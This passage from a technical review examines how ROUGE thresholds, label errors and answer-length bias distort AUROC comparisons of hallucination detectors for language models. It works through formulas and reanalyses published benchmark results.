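Qiu and Miikkulainen suggest that the advantage might grow further with better correctness checking, because a higher threshold is a stricter check. But a stricter check is not always more accurate. Chen and colleagues' hand labels give the argument some support for short answers, where a threshold of 0.7 made fewer errors than 0.3 on all three datasets. This is relevant because Qiu and Miikkulainen also used base models, with ten example answers in the prompt for three of the four datasets. At 1.0, however, the rule also marks every correct answer with an extra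 word as wrong, and no evidence suggests that this improves the labels.

The ranking does change in results from Chen and colleagues. They tested GPT2-Medium, a small and old language model, on SQuAD before and after training it on the dataset's answers. P(True) and self-evaluation both rely on asking the model whether its own answer is right, and predictive entropy measures the spread of its sampled answers. The AUROC percentages before training are below.

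| Detector | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 57.4 | 58.5 | 57.4 |
| Predictive entropy | 57.1 | 58.2 | 56.4 |
| Perplexity | 55.4 | 53.3 | 47.5 |
| P(True) | 54.3 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Self-evaluation | 43.4 | 40.6 | 35.2 |

P(True) rises from fourth place to first, and perplexity drops from slightly better than chance to slightly worse. The model got very few questions right, and the share of answers that the rule marks correct falls from 4.4% to 2.0%, so more than half of the answers initially marked correct lose that label. These AUROC figures are also rather noisy, because only about 120 answers are still marked correct at the 0.9 threshold.

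After training, the same model answered in the dataset's style, and the rule marked 67% of its answers correct at a threshold of 0.7 and 61% at 0.9. Changing the threshold moved each detector's AUROC by less than one point and left the ranking the same. The threshold matters more when many answers partly overlap with the reference than when most either match it or share nothing with it.

### The same threshold on a different score

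A threshold's meaning depends on the score it is applied to. Wang, Duan and colleagues labelled the same medical answers with ROUGE-L and with a trained model's sentence similarity, using a threshold of 0.5 for both. For the model WizardLM on questions about COVID-19, their full method came second of nine with an AUROC of 0.70 under the sentence-similarity labels, but seventh with an AUROC of 0.58 under the ROUGE-L labels.

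ROUGE-L takes word order into account and ROUGE-1 doesn't, but the choice between them makes little difference for very short answers, which have few words to reorder. On CoQA, Kuhn and colleagues got the same accuracy from both at a threshold of 0.3, and the two differed by 0.2 percentage points at 0.5. The choice between F1 and recall has a much larger effect on long answers. The 21-word answer about Fleming has an F1 of 0.17 and a recall of 1, so if a paper reports only "ROUGE-L above 0.5", readers can't tell whether it would label that answer correct.

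Software settings can also change the score of a one-word answer. ROUGE programs can reduce words to their stems before comparing them, which makes "citizen" match "citizens" and changes the score from 0 to 1. Authors therefore need to state the package and its settings along with the threshold.

### Should everyone use the same threshold?

There is a reasonable case for a shared, fixed threshold such as 0.3. It would let readers compare results across papers and stop authors from picking the threshold that favors their own method. Tuning the threshold requires human labels for each new model and dataset, and the resulting labels may still be poor, as Valjakka and colleagues' results show.

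A fixed threshold doesn't apply the same standard to every model. In the TriviaQA data from *The Illusion of Progress*, with no example answers in the prompt, a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 put Mistral almost 30 points behind Llama in accuracy, while the LLM judge put it only about six points behind. The threshold rejected many more of Mistral's correct answers than of Llama's.

A conventional threshold works better within a single experiment, where every detector has to classify the same answers with the same labels. It can also work across papers if they use the same answer format as well as the same threshold, for example by using the same prompt with the same short example answers. Most papers that borrowed a threshold of 0.3 or 0.5 for chat models did not also borrow the answer format.

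## What does label error do to a detector's AUROC?

The effect of label error on AUROC depends on whether the label rule's mistakes are related to the detector's score. If they are unrelated, every detector's AUROC moves towards 0.5 by the same proportion, and their ranking stays the same. If they are related, for example because the rule and the detector both depend on answer length, a useless detector can look like a good one.

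### Errors unrelated to the detector's score

The label rule's errors are independent of the detector if two conditions hold. Among answers that really are correct, the detector's scores must follow the same distribution whether the rule passes or fails the answer. The same must be true among answers that really are incorrect. Independent errors may still be frequent, and most of them may go in one direction.

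Two numbers then describe the labels:

- p is the share of answers labelled correct that really are correct.
- n is the share of answers labelled incorrect that really are incorrect.

Let A be the detector's true AUROC and M the measured one. M is the probability that a random answer labelled incorrect scores higher than a random answer labelled correct. Such a pair can arise in four ways:

| "Incorrect" label is | "Correct" label is | How often | Chance that the answer labelled incorrect scores higher |
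|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | n · p | A |
| Wrong | Right | (1 − n) · p | ½ |
| Right | Wrong | n · (1 − p) | ½ |
| Wrong | Wrong | (1 − n) · (1 − p) | 1 − A |

In the two middle rows, both answers are really correct or both are really incorrect, so each is equally likely to score higher. In the last row the labels are the wrong way round. Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives

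M = npA + ½[(1 − n)p + n(1 − p)] + (1 − n)(1 − p)(1 − A)

which simplifies to

M − ½ = (p + n − 1)(A − ½)

Label error multiplies an AUROC's distance from 0.5 by p + n − 1. If p is 0.9 and n is 0.7, this factor is 0.6, so two detectors with true AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.70 have measured AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.62. Their order is unchanged, but the gap between them shrinks from 0.10 to 0.06. A perfect detector has a measured AUROC of only (p + n)/2, which is 0.80 here.

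The ranking of detectors stays the same as long as p + n is greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the labels contain no information about correctness, and every detector has a measured AUROC of 0.5. If the sum is less than 1, the ranking reverses.

Santilli and colleagues prove the same result in a longer form. They call p and n "TPR" and "TNR", which is confusing because a true positive rate is normally the share of correct answers that the rule passes. They condition on the label instead, so their two quantities are predictive values. Their condition for preserving the ranking, TPR · TNR > FPR · FNR, is the same as p + n > 1. In their main text they also call the measured AUROC "unbiased" when this condition holds, but their appendix shows that it is biased towards 0.5, so only the ranking is preserved.

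A more general version dates from ten years earlier. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, studied how to train classifiers on data with wrong labels. They write α and β for the shares of wrong labels in the two labelled groups and show that

AUC_corrupted = (1 − α − β) · AUC + (α + β)/2

Setting α = 1 − p and β = 1 − n gives the formula above. Menon and colleagues count ties as half a win, whereas Santilli and colleagues assume that no two answers get the same score. Menon and colleagues call AUC "immune" to corruption, meaning that the scorer with the highest AUC on corrupted labels also has the highest AUC on clean ones, even though the AUC value itself changes.

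Label error also means that it takes more data to rank detectors reliably. If the factor is 0.5, the gap between two detectors is half as large while the sampling error stays about the same, so a researcher needs roughly four times as many answers to distinguish them. In a small test set, random label errors can favour one detector by chance, so the ranking is guaranteed only on average over many test sets.

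### The size of the factor for real labels

The human evaluations described earlier give rough estimates of p and n. The last column shows the AUROC that would be measured for a detector with a true AUROC of 0.80 if the label errors were independent of its score.

| Labels | p | n | Factor | True 0.80 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L above 0.3, Janiak and colleagues' sample | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
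| LLM judge, same sample | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ROUGE-L at tuned thresholds, Valjakka and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.65 |

The first two rows are not typical, because they come from the sample selected to include many conflicts between ROUGE and the judge. The third row covers 900 answers that were not selected this way. The rule agreed with the human labels on 73% of them, yet the factor is only about a half.

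These losses are largest for the best detectors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) calls label noise a "quality-dependent compressor" for this reason. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers and 10% of labels flipped at random, a perfect detector has a measured AUROC of 0.90, while one with a true AUROC of 0.55 has a measured AUROC of 0.54. The paper introduces a benchmark that avoids the problem by using tasks such as matrix multiplication, where a program can compute the exact answer.

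### Class balance

Researchers often describe label noise by a flip rate q, the probability that the rule mislabels any given answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, give a formula for random flips:

M = (1 − 2q) · A + q

The formula in Ielanskyi and colleagues' main text implies a factor of 1 − 2q, or 0.8 when 10% of labels are flipped. It matches the general formula only if correct and incorrect answers are equally common, because p and n then both equal 1 − q. Ielanskyi and colleagues state this assumption in their appendix but not beside the formula.

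The factor can be much smaller when the classes are unbalanced. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right and 900 wrong, and the rule flips 10% of the labels in each group.

- The rule labels 180 answers correct: 90 that are correct and 90 that are not. So p = 90/180 = 0.50.
- It labels 820 answers incorrect: 810 that are incorrect and 10 that are not. So n = 810/820 ≈ 0.99.

The factor is about 0.49, so a true AUROC of 0.80 measures about 0.65 instead of the 0.74 that the balanced formula predicts. Although the rule is right 90% of the time, incorrect answers are so much more common than correct ones that many of the answers it labels correct are actually incorrect.

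If c is the share of answers that are really correct, and c′ = c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q is the share that the rule labels correct, the factor is

p + n − 1 = (1 − 2q) · c(1 − c) / [c′(1 − c′)]

With 10% flips, this gives:

| Really correct answers | p | n | Factor | True 0.80 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
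| 5% | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The same happens, with p and n exchanged, when nearly all answers are correct, which is common with strong models. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, a panel of LLM judges marked 94% of one Llama model's SQuAD answers correct. If that is the true share, randomly flipping 5% of the labels gives a factor of 0.54, compared with 0.90 from the balanced formula.

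The same factor applies to every detector tested on the same answers, so class balance alone can't change their ranking, but it can distort comparisons between models or datasets. A detector may seem to work worse on a hard dataset only because the model gets few questions right, so the same flip rate lowers the detector's measured AUROC more.

### A detector that measures only length

None of this holds if the rule's errors are related to the detector's score. Suppose a model gives 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers, and half of each group are long. The detector scores every long answer 1 and every short answer 0. Length is unrelated to correctness here, so the true AUROC is 0.5, with ties counting as half.

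Now suppose the label rule fails every long answer and labels every short one correctly:

| | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled correct | 25 correct answers | None |
| Labelled incorrect | 25 incorrect answers | 25 correct and 25 incorrect answers |

All 25 answers labelled correct are short. Of the 75 labelled incorrect, 50 are long and score higher than any short answer, and 25 are short and tie with the answers labelled correct. The measured AUROC is 50/75 + ½ · 25/75 ≈ 0.83.

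The rule labels 75 of the 100 answers correctly, with p = 1 and n = 2/3. If its errors were independent of the score, the detector's measured AUROC would still be 0.5, because such errors only shrink the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which is already zero. The whole rise to 0.83 therefore comes from the bias that the rule and the detector share.

Other detectors tested on the same answers would get very different treatment:

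| Detector | True AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Scores long answers higher | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Scores short answers higher | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Good detector, unaffected by length | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Perfect detector, unaffected by length | 1.00 | 0.83 |

The length detector ties with the perfect one and beats the good one by 13 points. Collecting more answers would not fix this, because the label errors would follow the same pattern in a larger sample.

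Real detectors can depend on answer length without anyone intending it. Negative sequence probability is an example, because every extra token makes an answer less probable. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of about 0.35 and a 40-token answer about 0.015, so the longer answer looks much more doubtful. ROUGE-L F1 shares this bias against long answers.

Factors other than length could also link a detector's scores to label errors. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could do this, because a model tends to give them low probability and they may not match the reference answer. The link also arises when a trained probe has learned the labeling rule's mistakes from its training labels.

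### The general argument

Santilli and colleagues write g for the detector's score, h for the true label and ĥ for the rule's label, where 1 means correct. They split the measured AUROC into the same four cases as above:

M = Σ P(gᵢ < gⱼ | ĥᵢ = 1, ĥⱼ = 0, hᵢ = a, hⱼ = b) · P(hᵢ = a | ĥᵢ = 1) · P(hⱼ = b | ĥⱼ = 0)

The sum runs over the four combinations of a and b, each of which can be 0 or 1. If the errors are independent, the rule's labels can be dropped from the first probability, because they add no information about the scores once the true labels are known. The rule's labels have to stay if the rule and the detector share a bias. If the rule tends to pass answers that the detector scores as safe and fail those it scores as doubtful, regardless of whether the answers are correct, the first probability is higher in all four cases.

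The inequality in Santilli and colleagues' paper shows that a shared bias raises the measured AUROC above the value that independent errors would produce. Their conclusion that the measured AUROC must also exceed the true one goes slightly too far, because independent errors lower the AUROC of any detector better than chance. Suppose independent errors would lower a detector's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.65, and a shared bias adds back 0.05. The measured value of 0.70 is inflated by the bias but still below the true value of 0.80.

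Ielanskyi and colleagues separate the answers that the rule labels rightly from those it labels wrongly. Let A₁ be the detector's true AUROC on the first group and A₂ its true AUROC on the second. In the notation used here, their decomposition is

M = np · A₁ − (1 − n)(1 − p) · A₂ + ½[(1 − n) + (1 − p)]

The distortion therefore depends on how many answers the rule mislabels and how differently the detector performs on them. If A₁ = A₂, the expression reduces to the formula for independent errors.

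However, this decomposition leaves out part of the shared bias. It assumes that when exactly one label in a pair is wrong, each answer is equally likely to score higher. In the length example, A₁ is 0.75 and the formula gives 0.67, but the actual value is 0.83. The missing part comes from pairs of correct answers in which the rule wrongly fails the long one and passes the short one. The length detector scores the long one higher with probability 1 instead of the assumed ½.

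The effect of a few wrong labels on AUROC depends on which answers are mislabeled. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* derives that, for balanced data, e wrong labels among N answers can shift the AUROC by at most 2e/N. With 5% of labels wrong, random errors lower a true AUROC of 0.80 by 0.03, while the worst-placed errors could move it by up to 0.10. The same errors could in principle raise one detector's AUROC and lower another's.

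### An experiment with three kinds of wrong labels

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on answers that models had based on supplied documents, first with labels from several human annotators and then with less accurate labels. One set of less accurate labels came from an LLM judge that was wrong about 25% of the time, and another came from flipping 15% of the human labels at random. The paper reports accuracy and F1 instead of AUROC for this test, so the formulas above don't apply exactly, but the direction of the changes is informative.

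| Detector | Accuracy, human labels | Accuracy, LLM labels | Accuracy, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares several sampled answers | 75.7% | 74.7% | 57.8% |
| LLM judge with a few examples | 73.8% | 93.0% | 65.6% |
| LLM judge with an optimised prompt | 71.8% | 91.3% | 64.8% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral | 72.7% | 68.5% | 60.5% |

Random flips lowered every detector's accuracy. The LLM labels contained more errors than the randomly flipped labels, yet they raised two detectors' accuracy by almost 20 points and moved them from second and fourth place to first and second. Both detectors extend the prompt that produced the LLM labels, so they probably repeat many of the same mistakes. Shared bias can therefore come from a judge that resembles the detector, as well as from overlap scores or length.

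The researchers also replaced 15% of the labels with the votes of annotators who had disagreed with the majority. Accuracy fell by about 1 to 7 points, compared with 7 to 18 for random flips at the same rate. They suspect that people disagree mainly on borderline answers, where the detectors already make mistakes in both directions. If so, an answer's difficulty affects both label errors and detector errors, which reduces the effect of the label errors without necessarily pushing a score above its true value.

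Medical researchers face the same problem when they evaluate a new test against an imperfect reference test. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a constructed example in which the reference test misses half of all infections but produces no false positives. If the two tests' misses are independent, the new test's estimated sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If they tend to miss the same patients, with a correlation of 0.4, the estimate rises to 96%. In the simulations of *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, the estimated difference between two tests was strongly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The same situation arises when a length-sensitive detector is compared with one that ignores length. Standard corrections can't be relied on either,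 because the methods examined in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* performed poorly when the errors were correlated.

### How to recognise a shared bias

Independent errors can't raise an AUROC above its true value if the detector is better than chance. They lower it more when p + n is smaller. So if a detector scores higher under the worse of two sets of labels for the same answers, independent errors can't explain the difference, though sampling error might. The likely cause is a bias that the detector shares with the worse labels. *The Illusion of Progress* reports this pattern for many detectors when ROUGE replaces an LLM judge.

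The better labels contain errors too, which leaves two other possible explanations. The first is that the supposedly better labels are worse on this dataset. In one of the most extreme cases in *The Illusion of Progress*, effective rank has an AUROC of 0.925 under ROUGE labels and 0.678 under the judge's labels. Even if ROUGE made no errors, the judge's factor would have to be as low as 0.178/0.425 ≈ 0.42 for independent errors to explain the gap. The factor was about 0.71 on the sample that people also labelled. That sample was unusual, but the judge would have to be far less reliable on the full dataset for this explanation to work.

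The second possibility is that the judge has its own bias, which lowers the detector's AUROC. For instance, if a judge too readily accepts long wrong answers, a detector that correctly flags them will be marked as mistaken. Comparing two automatic label sources can't rule this out, because it shows that at least one source's errors are related to the detector's scores, but not which source's.

Comparing several detectors can also show whether label errors are related to detector scores, even when nobody knows which labels are better. If the errors are independent, switching labels multiplies every detector's distance from 0.5 by the same number. For example, if one detector's AUROC falls from 0.80 to 0.70, its distance shrinks by a third, so another at 0.65 should fall to 0.60. If it rises to 0.75 instead, and the sample is large enough to rule out chance, at least one set of labels has errors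 related to a detector's score. Santilli and colleagues reason similarly when they infer a shared bias from the changing ranks of negative sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes. This comparison can still miss a bias that affects all the detectors alike.

With human labels for a sample of answers, the researcher can check this more directly. Among the answers that people accept, the researcher can compare the detector's scores for those the rule failed and those it passed. If the rule's errors are independent of the detector's scores, a failed answer outscores a passed one about half the time. For the length detector in the example above, the failed answer always scores higher.

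## How far have reported detection results been distorted?

The most direct evidence comes from *The Illusion of Progress*, which reports six detectors' scores on the same answers with ROUGE-L labels and with an LLM judge's labels. Most AUROCs were lower with the judge's labels, by as much as 0.27, and the top-ranked detector usually changed. But the distortion was small for one of the two answering models when it was given example answers, and several detectors scored higher with the judge's labels than with ROUGE-L labels.

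### The same answers, labelled twice

Janiak and colleagues had two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, answer 3,610 questions from NQ-Open, 4,150 from SQuAD (without the passages) and 3,842 from TriviaQA. They labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o-mini, whose labels had matched human judgments much better than ROUGE's. For detectors that compare several answers, they sampled ten more answers per question.

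The table shows AUROCs for two settings without example answers in the prompt: the one with the largest average drop and the one with the most increases. LogDet, the only detector in the table not introduced earlier, measures how spread out the hidden states are within a single answer.

| Detector | Mistral on NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral on NQ-Open: judge | Llama on TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama on TriviaQA: judge |
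|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.604 | 0.509 |
| Answer length alone | 0.934 | 0.634 | 0.760 | 0.691 |

The paper's abstract describes perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure. Dividing by the ROUGE figure, 0.852, as readers would expect, gives 31%. The paper does divide by the ROUGE figure when comparing prompts with and without examples, so percentages from the two tables are not comparable. Neither 45.9% nor 31% describes the loss very well, because a useless detector scores 0.5 rather than 0. Perplexity's margin over chance shrank from 0.352 to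 0.084, a loss of about three-quarters.

Across both models and all three datasets, 28 of the 36 detector scores were lower under the judge and 8 were higher, seven of them for Llama. Averaged over the datasets, perplexity, semantic entropy and length-normalised entropy all scored better for Llama under the judge, some only slightly, so the paper's conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" fits only Mistral.

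The paper also reports larger drops in PR-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve. These are harder to interpret because a random detector's PR-AUC equals the share of answers labeled incorrect. For Mistral on NQ-Open, that share was 92.2% under ROUGE and 61.0% under the judge, so guessing would score about 0.92 and 0.61. Semantic entropy's PR-AUC fell from 0.956 under ROUGE to 0.725 under the judge, but its margin over guessing grew from about 0.03 to 0.12.

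### How much of a score was inflation?

The same label counts give a rough estimate of the inflation. ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct and the judge marked 39.0% correct, so at least 31.2% of the answers were incorrect according to ROUGE but correct according to the judge. That is at least a third of the 92.2% that ROUGE marked incorrect.

If those errors had been unrelated to the detectors' scores, they would have moved every AUROC at least a third of the way towards 0.5. If we treat the judge's labels as true, semantic entropy's AUROC of 0.729 would have dropped to at most 0.65 under ROUGE, and perplexity's 0.584 to at most 0.56. The reported ROUGE figures were 0.836 and 0.852. The shared bias therefore added at least 0.18 to semantic entropy's AUROC and 0.29 to perplexity's, more than the simple differences between the ROUGE and judge figures. Janiak and colleagues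 single out semantic entropy as relatively stable, yet even its AUROC under ROUGE was badly inflated here.

For Llama on TriviaQA, ROUGE marked 58.8% of answers correct and the judge marked 71.1%, so at least 30% of ROUGE's "incorrect" labels were wrong. Errors unrelated to the scores would have reduced semantic entropy's 0.832 to at most 0.73. The reported figure under ROUGE was 0.769, which suggests some shared bias, but not enough to offset the effect of the wrong labels, so ROUGE understated semantic entropy's performance.

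These estimates depend on the judge, which also makes mistakes. The choice of judge may matter more than sampling error, which would be around 0.01 for an AUROC of 0.85, even with only about 280 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers passing the ROUGE rule. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that the standard deviation of a detector's AUROC across judges and prompts could reach 0.04. That is far too little to explain perplexity's fall of 0.27, but the choice of judge could explain many of the smaller changes in either direction.

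### Answer length as a detector

Answer length makes the shared bias easy to see. Under ROUGE labels, scoring longer answers as more likely to be wrong gave a higher AUROC than any of the six detectors in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, including 0.934 for Mistral on NQ-Open. In the sixth, Llama on TriviaQA, length scored 0.760 and semantic entropy scored 0.769.

An answer of more than five words cannot pass a threshold of 0.3 against a one-word reference. When fewer than 8% of answers pass, a detector can largely reproduce the labels by recognising very short answers. Under the judge's labels, the score for answer length fell to 0.634 on NQ-Open, a larger drop than any detector's in the same setting.

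Several detectors produce scores that correlate strongly with answer length. For EigenScore, the correlation was 0.83 with Llama and 0.89 with Mistral, and for effective rank it was 0.76 and 0.80. Both detectors' AUROC fell a lot when the judge replaced ROUGE. Semantic entropy had lower correlations, 0.44 and 0.63, and its AUROC fell less. But perplexity had a correlation of 0.84 with Llama, and its average AUROC rose slightly under the judge. A strong correlation with length is therefore a warning sign, but it doesn't predict how far a detector's AUROC will fall.

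Length also carries some real information about whether an answer is correct. In a sample of 1,000 TriviaQA questions that Mistral answered after seeing five examples, the answers the judge marked incorrect had a median length of 44, against 16 for those it marked correct. On the full TriviaQA set with the same prompt, length alone had an AUROC of 0.729 for Mistral under the judge's labels. It may therefore be partly justified for a detector to use length, and removing all effects of length from an evaluation would remove this information along with the bias.

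How well answer length signals an incorrect answer depends on the prompt. When Janiak and colleagues asked for concise answers, incorrect ones averaged 66 in length and correct ones 30. When they asked for detailed and comprehensive answers, both averaged 197, so length would barely help a detector tell them apart.

The preprint of *The Illusion of Progress* says that simple length measures "rival or exceed" detectors such as semantic entropy. Under the judge's labels, length only occasionally matches or beats semantic entropy. Without examples in the prompt, semantic entropy beat all three length measures (the main answer's length, and the average and standard deviation of the sampled answers' lengths) for both models on every dataset. With examples, average length tied with it once and beat it once, by 0.705 to 0.698 for Mistral on SQuAD. Length is more competitive with the other detectors.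 For Mistral without examples, the main answer's length averaged 0.644 across the datasets, ahead of four of the six detectors.

### Which detector comes first?

A researcher choosing a detector may care less about its exact AUROC than about whether it beats the alternatives. In most of these settings, which detector came out best also depended on the choice of labels. The next table gives the best of the six detectors under ROUGE, then under the judge.

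| Model and prompt | NQ-Open | SQuAD | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no examples | Effective rank; semantic entropy | Effective rank; semantic entropy | Semantic entropy; semantic entropy |
| Llama, five examples | Perplexity; perplexity | Perplexity; perplexity | Semantic entropy and perplexity tied; semantic entropy |
| Mistral, no examples | Effective rank; semantic entropy | EigenScore; semantic entropy | Effective rank; semantic entropy |
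| Mistral, five examples | Effective rank; semantic entropy | Effective rank; semantic entropy | Effective rank; semantic entropy |

The top-ranked detector differed between ROUGE labels and the judge's labels in eight of the twelve settings. In the six settings without examples, semantic entropy ranked first once under ROUGE and all six times under the judge. For Mistral, the correlation between detectors' AUROCs under the two kinds of labels was only 0.55, with the length measures included.

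Janiak and colleagues adapted effective rank as a hallucination detector themselves. Its AUROC of 0.925 on NQ-Open under ROUGE could have made it look like a successful new method, but under the judge it fell to 0.678 there and to 0.511 on SQuAD. They report it as a negative result that shows how ROUGE can mislead people developing detectors.

For Llama with five examples, the best detection method was the same under ROUGE labels and judge labels on every dataset. The model's measured accuracy was also similar under both: 28.1% with ROUGE and 29.2% with the judge on NQ-Open, 22.0% and 18.3% on SQuAD, and 63.7% and 69.4% on TriviaQA. For Mistral, the accuracy gaps remained larger, at 7 to 16 points, and the best method changed on every dataset.

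Including examples in the prompt reduced the distortion for both models. When each detector's AUROC was averaged over the three datasets, the typical difference between ROUGE and judge labels fell from 0.05 to 0.02 for Llama and from 0.12 to 0.08 for Mistral. But for length-normalised entropy on Mistral, the difference rose from 0.05 to about 0.10. Even with examples, perplexity ranked second of six detectors for Mistral under ROUGE and last under the judge.

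### Were some of the scores reversed?

The paper reports 216 AUROCs in total for detectors and length measures, and none is below 0.5. Many are so close to 0.5 that chance alone should have put a few below it, which makes individual figures harder to interpret.

Mistral's perplexity result is even stranger, because its AUROC is 0.852 when it should normally be below 0.5 under ROUGE labels. Perplexity correlates negatively with answer length (−0.42), so the detector tends to score longer answers as safer, while ROUGE usually labels them incorrect.

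A likely explanation is that the researchers reversed a detector's scores whenever its AUROC was below 0.5, which would turn 0.148 into 0.852, although the paper doesn't mention doing this. If that happened here, ROUGE tended to mark Mistral's more confident answers as wrong, which is the opposite of what perplexity should detect. Someone using the detector without labels couldn't know that its scores needed reversing.

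The drop from 0.852 to 0.584 would then be hard to interpret as a loss of performance, because perplexity might rise with errors under one set of labels, ROUGE's or the judge's, and fall with them under the other. It would also mean that the ROUGE labels distorted perplexity's result even more than the published figures show. The length and EigenScore results are less puzzling, since both scores rise with length.

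### The repetition experiment

Janiak and colleagues also tried to manipulate the results by repeating sentences in Mistral's answers. Repetition adds no facts, so it should not affect whether an answer is correct. The AUROC under ROUGE labels rose anyway:

| Dataset | Original answers | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
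| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

Under the ROUGE formula, repeating a correct answer can change its label. Suppose the reference is "Canberra" and the model answers "The capital is Canberra". The score is 2/5 = 0.40, which passes a threshold of 0.3. If the model repeats the sentence, the answer has eight words but still only one matching word, so the score falls to 2/9 ≈ 0.22 and the answer fails.

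With a one-word reference, an answer that appears twice in full can pass only if the original had at most two words, and one that appears five times can pass only if the original was a single word. The label then depends on whether the model answered in one word, which is much easier to predict than whether it was right.

The experiment shows that ROUGE labels can reward verbosity in a detector test, but it is weak evidence about the size of the effect. The table doesn't name the detector. Its starting values for NQ-Open and TriviaQA match perplexity's in the main results, so perplexity is the obvious candidate. On SQuAD, however, the table starts at an AUROC of 0.842, while the main results give perplexity 0.516. At least one of these figures may be a mistake, or the two experiments may have differed in a way the paper doesn't explain.

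Repetition can also change perplexity, because a model usually predicts repeated text more easily. The paper doesn't separate that effect from the change in labels, and it reports no corresponding results under the judge. The rise in AUROC could therefore come from the labels, the detector or both.

### Rankings under seven label rules

The results so far compare ROUGE with one judge. Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven label rules, four datasets and four models: Falcon-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Mistral-7B. They kept the answers and detector scores fixed, and the ranking of the detectors still changed with the label rule, even after averaging over all the models and datasets.

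Results for negative sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed the most with the choice of label. Answer length, measured in tokens or characters, was competitive with real detectors under lexical and embedding-based labels but ranked last under LLM-based ones. The three labelling rules that agreed best with people (a prompted judge, AlignScore and ROUGE-L recall) produced more consistent rankings, although AUROC values still varied.

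Santilli and colleagues suggest that length bias may explain why negative sequence probability ranked so high in LM-Polygraph, a 2023 benchmark by Fadeeva and colleagues that used ROUGE-L and BERTScore. This is plausible because ROUGE-L F1 and negative sequence probability are both biased against long answers, but Santilli and colleagues did not re-score the benchmark's answers to confirm it.

Santilli and colleagues' finding that length ranks last under a judge seems to conflict with *The Illusion of Progress*, by Janiak and colleagues, where length does fairly well. The prompts may explain the difference. Santilli and colleagues asked for one brief but complete sentence, which limits how much answers can vary in length. Janiak and colleagues asked for the briefest possible answer and got anything from a single word to a paragraph. Models may also be more likely to follow that instruction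 when they know the answer, which would make length more informative.

### Choosing a label rule to flatter a detector

If rankings depend on the label rule, a researcher could try several rules and report the one that favours a particular method. Ielanskyi and colleagues measured how much this could improve a detector's ranking. They compared 14 detectors, including simple baselines, by counting how often each finished in the top three across combinations of question-answering datasets and models. Their reference ranking averaged the results from several LLM judges and prompts. They then looked for the label rule and settings that improved each detector's ranking.

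| Detector | In the top three, averaged judges | In the top three, most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Answer length | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| TokenSAR, which weights tokens by importance | 6.2% | 6.2% |

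The detector that looks only at an answer's least probable token rarely finished in the top three, but with a favourable rule it did so in half of the cases, and answer length did so in more than half. TokenSAR gained nothing, so choosing a favourable rule can't make every method look good.

The exact gains need some caution because the two columns may cover different sets of cases. The reference percentages are all multiples of one-sixteenth, which fits 16 combinations of dataset and model, but several of the others, including perplexity's 44.4%, are not. The experiment also shows what selection could achieve, but not whether researchers have done it. A researcher who copies a threshold from an earlier paper without trying others may still happen to use one that helps their method.

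Some apparently reasonable label rules have software faults that make selection easier. Ielanskyi and colleagues found that a widely used implementation of ROUGE-2, which compares pairs of words, returns 0 whenever either text has only one word. Its BLEU function does the same if either text has fewer than four words. With the reference "Paris", even the answer "Paris" scores 0 on both. Many references in these datasets have only one or two words, so these rules can mark a perfect answer incorrect.

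On CoQA and SQuAD, detector rankings based on ROUGE-2 and BLEU surprisingly agreed with the judges' rankings better than those based on the other ROUGE metrics did. Given the fault, this can hardly mean that ROUGE-2 and BLEU label individual answers well. Similar detector rankings are therefore not enough to show that a label rule is accurate.

### What authors' robustness checks can show

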